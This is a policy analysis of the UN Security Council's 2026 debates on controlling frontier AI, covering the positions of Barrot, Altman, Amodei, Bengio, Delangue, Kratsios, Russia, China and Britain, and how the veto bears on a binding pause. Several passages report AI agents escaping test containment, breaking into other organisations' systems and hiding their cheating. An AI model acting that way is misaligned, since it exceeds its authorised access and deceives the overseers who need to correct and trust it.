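It is also possible that nobody will be ready to take over on 1 January. Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter does not specify what happens if the Council cannot agree. The one precedent is from 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, and the General Assembly extended his time in office by three years on its own authority. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him,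 and he resigned in 1952. A Secretary-General who stayed on in that way would struggle to bring rival powers together for a summit on AI.

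## The Security Council on frontier AI, September and November 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day after Guterres and Trump addressed the General Assembly, the Security Council met to discuss the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The Council had held formal meetings on AI in each of the three previous years, but this was the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

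Members had recent incidents to discuss. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's timeline of a July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

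### France's case for involving the Council

France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. Weapons in these fields can threaten international peace, so on this view AI falls within the Council's remit. Resolution 1540 is a good precedent for this argument, since it already requires every state to keep biological and chemical weapons from terrorists.

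However, the argument is mostly about misuse. An AI system could escape its developers without helping anyone to make a weapon, so France needed another reason for the Council to deal with loss of control. The Australian case suggests one. An American company's software had entered a foreign government's system, apparently without any official ordering it. If an agent entered a hostile country's power grid in the same way, that country might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Article 34 of the UN Charter allows the Council to investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, which would include such an incident.

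Barrot also said that AI's capabilities must advance in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and to establish a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age, when, he said, countries had to regulate the atom to get the most out of it and avoid the worst.

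Barrot's remark about speed applies to every use of AI, so it is relevant to a limit on development. But governments could help control keep pace with capabilities either by slowing capabilities or by spending more on control, and the report does not give Barrot's preference. He also named no danger sign that would require a developer to stop. His position therefore belongs at step three of the scale of endorsement (safeguards while development continues).

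### What the four briefers wanted

France invited Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, and the heads of three American companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. No Chinese company addressed the Council, so ambassadors had no chance to ask one whether it would slow down if its American rivals did.

The table sorts the main requests, most of which come from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

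| Request | Who made it | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reporting or disclosure of AI incidents | All four | Three |
| Common standards for measuring or testing frontier AI | Altman and Amodei | Three |
| Ways to verify commitments | Amodei | Three |
| Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did | Delangue | Three |
| Ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Two |
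| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | Three or four, depending on the licence |
| No building of systems without strong evidence of safety | Altman | Four |

#### Altman's condition for building AI

Altman warned the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said companies should not build advanced systems unless they can provide strong evidence that people can align and monitor them and keep them safe. This is a conditional halt, because he specified both the safeguard and what companies should not do without it.

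This rule would be demanding if anyone enforced it. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment. A strict regulator might have concluded that OpenAI did not yet have strong evidence of safety and should stop building more capable agents. But Altman was describing how companies ought to behave, and Xinhua reports no promise from him to stop anything in the meantime.

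The evidence can also come too late, because developers often cannot tell what a model will do until they have trained it. A regulator could address this by dividing a large training run into stages and requiring satisfactory test results before each new stage began. Somebody would still have to decide what counted as strong evidence, and if that were left to the company, it could keep lowering its standard.

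Altman seemed to accept that companies should not have the final say. He told members that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them. His requests for international action were more modest. He asked governments for common standards, incident reports, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another of new vulnerabilities.

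#### Amodei's three areas for cooperation

In his essay eleven days earlier, Amodei had asked developers and governments to slow down. At the Council he focused on agreements that might make a slowdown possible. Neither Xinhua nor *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he repeated the request.

He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans its members from developing such weapons by any means. Repeating that ban for AI would add little, but a new agreement would add more if it required governments to make companies test whether their models can help someone build a biological weapon, and to keep unsafe models off the market.

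Second, he proposed systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and verify one another's commitments. The convention on biological weapons has no inspectorate, so these systems would fill a gap in his first proposal. They could also support a later limit on development, because a government is more likely to restrain its companies if it can check that its rivals are restraining theirs.

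Finally, he wanted global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of serious incidents. He said loss of control could happen if AI's capabilities accelerated beyond developers' ability to control them. That concern is about speed, but standard tests would slow AI development only if a company had to stop when its model failed one.

#### Bengio on licences and the race

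Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of an AI incident, and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. The Scientific Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so he made the call for licensing on his own behalf, not the Panel's.

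The effect of a licence would depend on when a company needs it. Medicines regulators usually require a company to get permission before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. If AI developers needed a licence only to release a model, they could still train and run more powerful ones internally. Such a rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation. Requiring a licence to begin training would be a conditional halt if the regulator could refuse it on safety grounds.

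Bengio also answered the companies' claim that competition forces them to keep going. He said the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices. They had said they would slow down if they could, and he argued that they could.

This is literally true, since no law requires a company to train its next model. But the companies mean that if they slowed down alone, they would lose customers and investors while their rivals carried on. Bengio's reply is stronger against the companies as a group, because if several leading developers all prefer a slower pace, they could agree on one. Their lawyers might object that competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, an obstacle that the US government could most easily remove for American companies. The reply also does not cover Chinese developers, who had made no such offer to the Council.

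#### Delangue on secrecy and open-source AI

Delangue, speaking by video link, represented the company that the agents had attacked. He wanted developers to share complete records of what their agents do, so that others could learn from an attack. He thought the greatest danger came from unequal access to powerful AI, whether between attackers and defenders or between a few countries and everyone else.

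He proposed wider use of open-source AI as a remedy, which would spread control among more people. He also warned against letting fear and images from science fiction drive decisions. He had recent experience to draw on, but also a commercial interest in this advice, because Hugging Face's business is hosting models that anyone can download.

Wider access would help outside researchers find faults in a model and help hospitals or small companies defend themselves. But it would also make a limit on development harder to enforce, as would the open models that LeCun promoted to the Council in 2024. If the danger is loss of control rather than concentrated power, more copies might also create more chances for something to go wrong.

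### The United States rejects a pause

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, again spoke for the United States. He told the Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with new structures of global governance. He did not object to international dialogue, but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

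A year earlier, Kratsios had dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation. This time, at least in the passages Borenstein and Peltz quote, he disputed only what should follow from the worries. This position is slightly more open, because a government that takes a danger seriously can change its mind about the remedy. But as policy, it rules out steps four and five, and any version of step three run by an international body.

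Kratsios's reason was that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in AI's benefits. Those benefits may be large. Amodei told the same meeting that Anthropic had announced the discovery of a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. A pause could delay better treatments, and some people could die waiting for them. This is a weaker reason not to pause if the risk of losing control of AI is substantial, because delayed treatments would still arrive, while people might never regain control of an AI system that escaped. Kratsios's argument therefore depends on how large the risk is, and the passages that reporters quoted do not include an estimate.

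Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that the White House and its allies were "lonely" in insisting that AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments. This fairly describes the mood that week. But the United States was less isolated than the headline suggests on international control of AI, because Russia did not want an international body to control AI either.

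### Russia and China

Russia's deputy representative said that reducing AI's risks meant first of all ensuring that people control how it functions. He wanted each state to decide on those controls itself. He accepted international dialogue if it was inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

Russia thus accepted that AI needs controls, which the White House was reluctant to accept, but Russia's conditions would make an international limit very difficult. National controls would let a country with weak rules attract developers from countries with strict rules. Decisions by consensus would let any participating state block a limit, including states with no frontier AI. The position is consistent with Russia's 2023 statement to the Council opposing supranational oversight bodies for AI.

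China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security, so that AI would benefit humanity. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China also asked for shared global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

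China was therefore more receptive to UN oversight than either the United States or Russia. It is unclear how much this would matter in practice. As long as the United States refuses, China can support oversight without having to decide whether to admit inspectors to its own data centres. "Equal attention" to development and security is also vague enough to justify almost any pace of development. The United States and China did agree that week on a narrow arrangement about AI incidents, but they did so bilaterally rather than through the UN.

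### The United Kingdom turns to the G20

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the heads of the AI companies were "telling us in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right", he added. He argued that people would get the full benefits of AI only once it was regulated. This was a clear change from 2025, when David Lammy told the Council that resilience was the only way forward.

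Miliband promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. He wanted a single set of global standards to ensure that AI is developed safely. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office.

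Burnham's principle could become a strict rule that nobody may build a system people cannot control, so a developer who cannot show that people can control its system would have to stop. But a government could also satisfy the principle by requiring an off switch and a human supervisor, without checking whether either would work against a very capable system. Britain's position remains at step three until it chooses between these readings.

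The G20 has some advantages over the Council for this purpose. Its members include the United States, China and large developing countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, which have no permanent seat on the Council. No member has a formal veto, but leaders usually issue declarations by consensus, and these are not binding. In an article for the think tank Chatham House, *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control and points out that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Moving the discussion to the G20 therefore does not avoid American opposition.

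### Elected members and developing countries

The ten elected members of the Council in 2026 were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Latvia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia had spoken in the 2025 debate, and none of them had asked for a slowdown. Press coverage of the September meeting focused on the companies and the permanent members.

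Seven of the ten elected members belong to the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries that has made access to AI its first priority. These seven have only a small share of the world's computing power, but together they can block a resolution by abstaining. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and only eight would remain without theirs, even if all five permanent members voted in favor. A draft limit on frontier AI would therefore probably need to offer developing countries something, such as computing power for research or guaranteed access to existing systems.

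UN members' interest in AI has grown. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that September mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. The statements dealt with control, accountability and equal access, so the count does not show how many countries wanted AI to develop more slowly.

India, which is not on the Council, spoke at the open debate in November. It asked for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, which would limit how AI is used. Its ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, also said that AI tools and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate crises, according to ANI's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). A country that hopes to use AI this way may support strict rules for weapons but be wary of anything that delays new civilian systems.

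### Guterres's proposals in November

Latvia held the Council's presidency for the first time in November 2026 and chose new technologies as one of its priorities. On the 24th, Latvia's president chaired an open debate titled "Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change", according to the Valsts prezidenta kanceleja's *TIEŠRAIDE* (2026), a notice from his office. The subject was much broader than in September and included drones and disinformation as well as frontier AI.

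Guterres said that AI was changing economies and security faster than institutions could adapt. He wanted governments to use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to build cooperation on frontier AI, and Xinhua reports four elements:

- Common baselines for frontier AI systems.
- Common methods to evaluate and verify risks.
- The safeguards that those risks demand.
- A multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight.

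In September, Guterres had already asked the General Assembly for the framework and for joint testing. The common baselines were more specific than the "common safeguards" in that speech, because a baseline implies a minimum that every frontier developer must meet. But he did not say what the minimum should be, and that would determine whether his proposal limited development.

Guterres's wording would allow the baseline to include a conditional halt, but does not require one. For example, the baseline could require every company to test whether its new models can copy themselves to other computers, and to send the results to an international office. A company whose model could do so would report the result and continue its work. If the baseline also forbade further training until the company had fixed the problem, that rule would be a conditional halt.

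Guterres's phrase about verifying risks referred to checking how dangerous an AI system is. It is easy to misread because in arms control, verification means checking that a state keeps a promise, for example by counting its missiles. Governments need to measure risk to decide where a limit should be, and they need to check compliance to know whether anyone is breaking it. An agency that could only measure risk might establish that a model was dangerous but be unable to discover that a company was secretly training another. Amodei's proposal in September had covered both kinds of check.

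#### Holding companies to account

Guterres also demanded accountability from companies, saying that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable". He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers of these technologies to account, and that AI should meet the same standard.

Regulators in all three industries can refuse permission in advance, so the same standard for AI would be close to the licensing that Bengio had asked the Council for two months earlier. Guterres did not draw that conclusion in the passages Xinhua reports, and his words would also fit a system in which companies simply pay compensation after an accident.

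#### The race as a threat to peace

He then described three risks that unregulated AI posed to peace and security. The first was its use in war, including to select targets. He called the possible integration of AI into the control of nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe" and repeated his call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The second was the spread of falsehoods, because parties cannot agree on peace if they disagree about what is real.

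The third was an uncontrolled race, driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states. Xinhua's account then moves to energy, water and minerals, which AI consumes in large quantities and which were already causing tension between countries. It does not return at this point to the "responsible pacing" Guterres had mentioned in September. Guterres told members that the Council had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility.

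Countries could share minerals fairly and still rush to build AI that nobody knows how to control. A slower pace would ease both the race for minerals and the race to build more capable systems, since companies would need fewer new data centres. Guterres treated the race mainly as a competition for resources and power. This gave the Council a reason to concern itself with the speed of AI development, but he did not ask the Council to address it.

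### No agreed text

Neither meeting appears to have produced a resolution or presidential statement on frontier AI. Borenstein and Peltz mention none in their report on the September meeting, nor does Xinhua in its account of Guterres's November speech. Every member has to agree to the wording of a presidential statement, so the American position would have made one supporting common international standards very hard to obtain.

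On 11 September, the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over its language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Members would probably find it much harder to agree on limits for companies in their own countries than on terrorists' use of AI, which hardly any government defends.

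The Council has looked for less formal ways to work. It held an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) notes on its page about the November debate that a new informal group of experts on technology and security first met on 18 November. Such a group cannot adopt rules, but it can bring in specialists and build up knowledge between meetings, which would help members draft a limit if they ever wanted one.

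Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

### What a veto would mean for a binding limit

No permanent member could veto either debate, because decisions about the Council's agenda are procedural and need only nine votes. A resolution requiring states to license or pause frontier AI could be vetoed, so it would fail if the United States voted against it, even if the other fourteen members voted in favor.

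The United States could cast that vote even though the resolution would mainly affect its own companies. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on measures under Chapter VII, which would probably be the basis for a binding order to all states. An American abstention would let the resolution pass. The United States could conceivably abstain on a duty to report serious incidents, since it had already accepted a version of this with China, but it is very unlikely to abstain on a pause while the policy Kratsios described remains in place.

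In December 2021, twelve Council members supported a draft resolution that would have made the security risks of climate change part of the Council's regular work, but Russia vetoed it. A limit on AI development would require considerably more of the permanent members than that draft, which would not have limited anyone's emissions.

If the United States vetoed a limit, it would have to hear other countries' objections in public, because since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. The Assembly could then recommend the same limit, though no state would have to obey it. Drafters usually try to avoid a veto by removing whatever a permanent member objects to before the vote, so the threat alone can turn a binding halt into a request for voluntary testing.

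The veto could also make a moratorium difficult to end. If the Council ordered states to suspend large training runs and set no end date, lifting the order would take another decision, which any permanent member could block. The sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, and the United States and Britain kept the main ones in force for more than a decade while other permanent members wanted to ease them. An American government otherwise willing to pause might fear that China would veto ending the pause, and China might fear the same of the United States. The Council could reduce this fear by making the order expire after, say, a year unless members voted to renew it. But then any permanent member could let training resume by vetoing the renewal, even if no one had found a way to control the systems.
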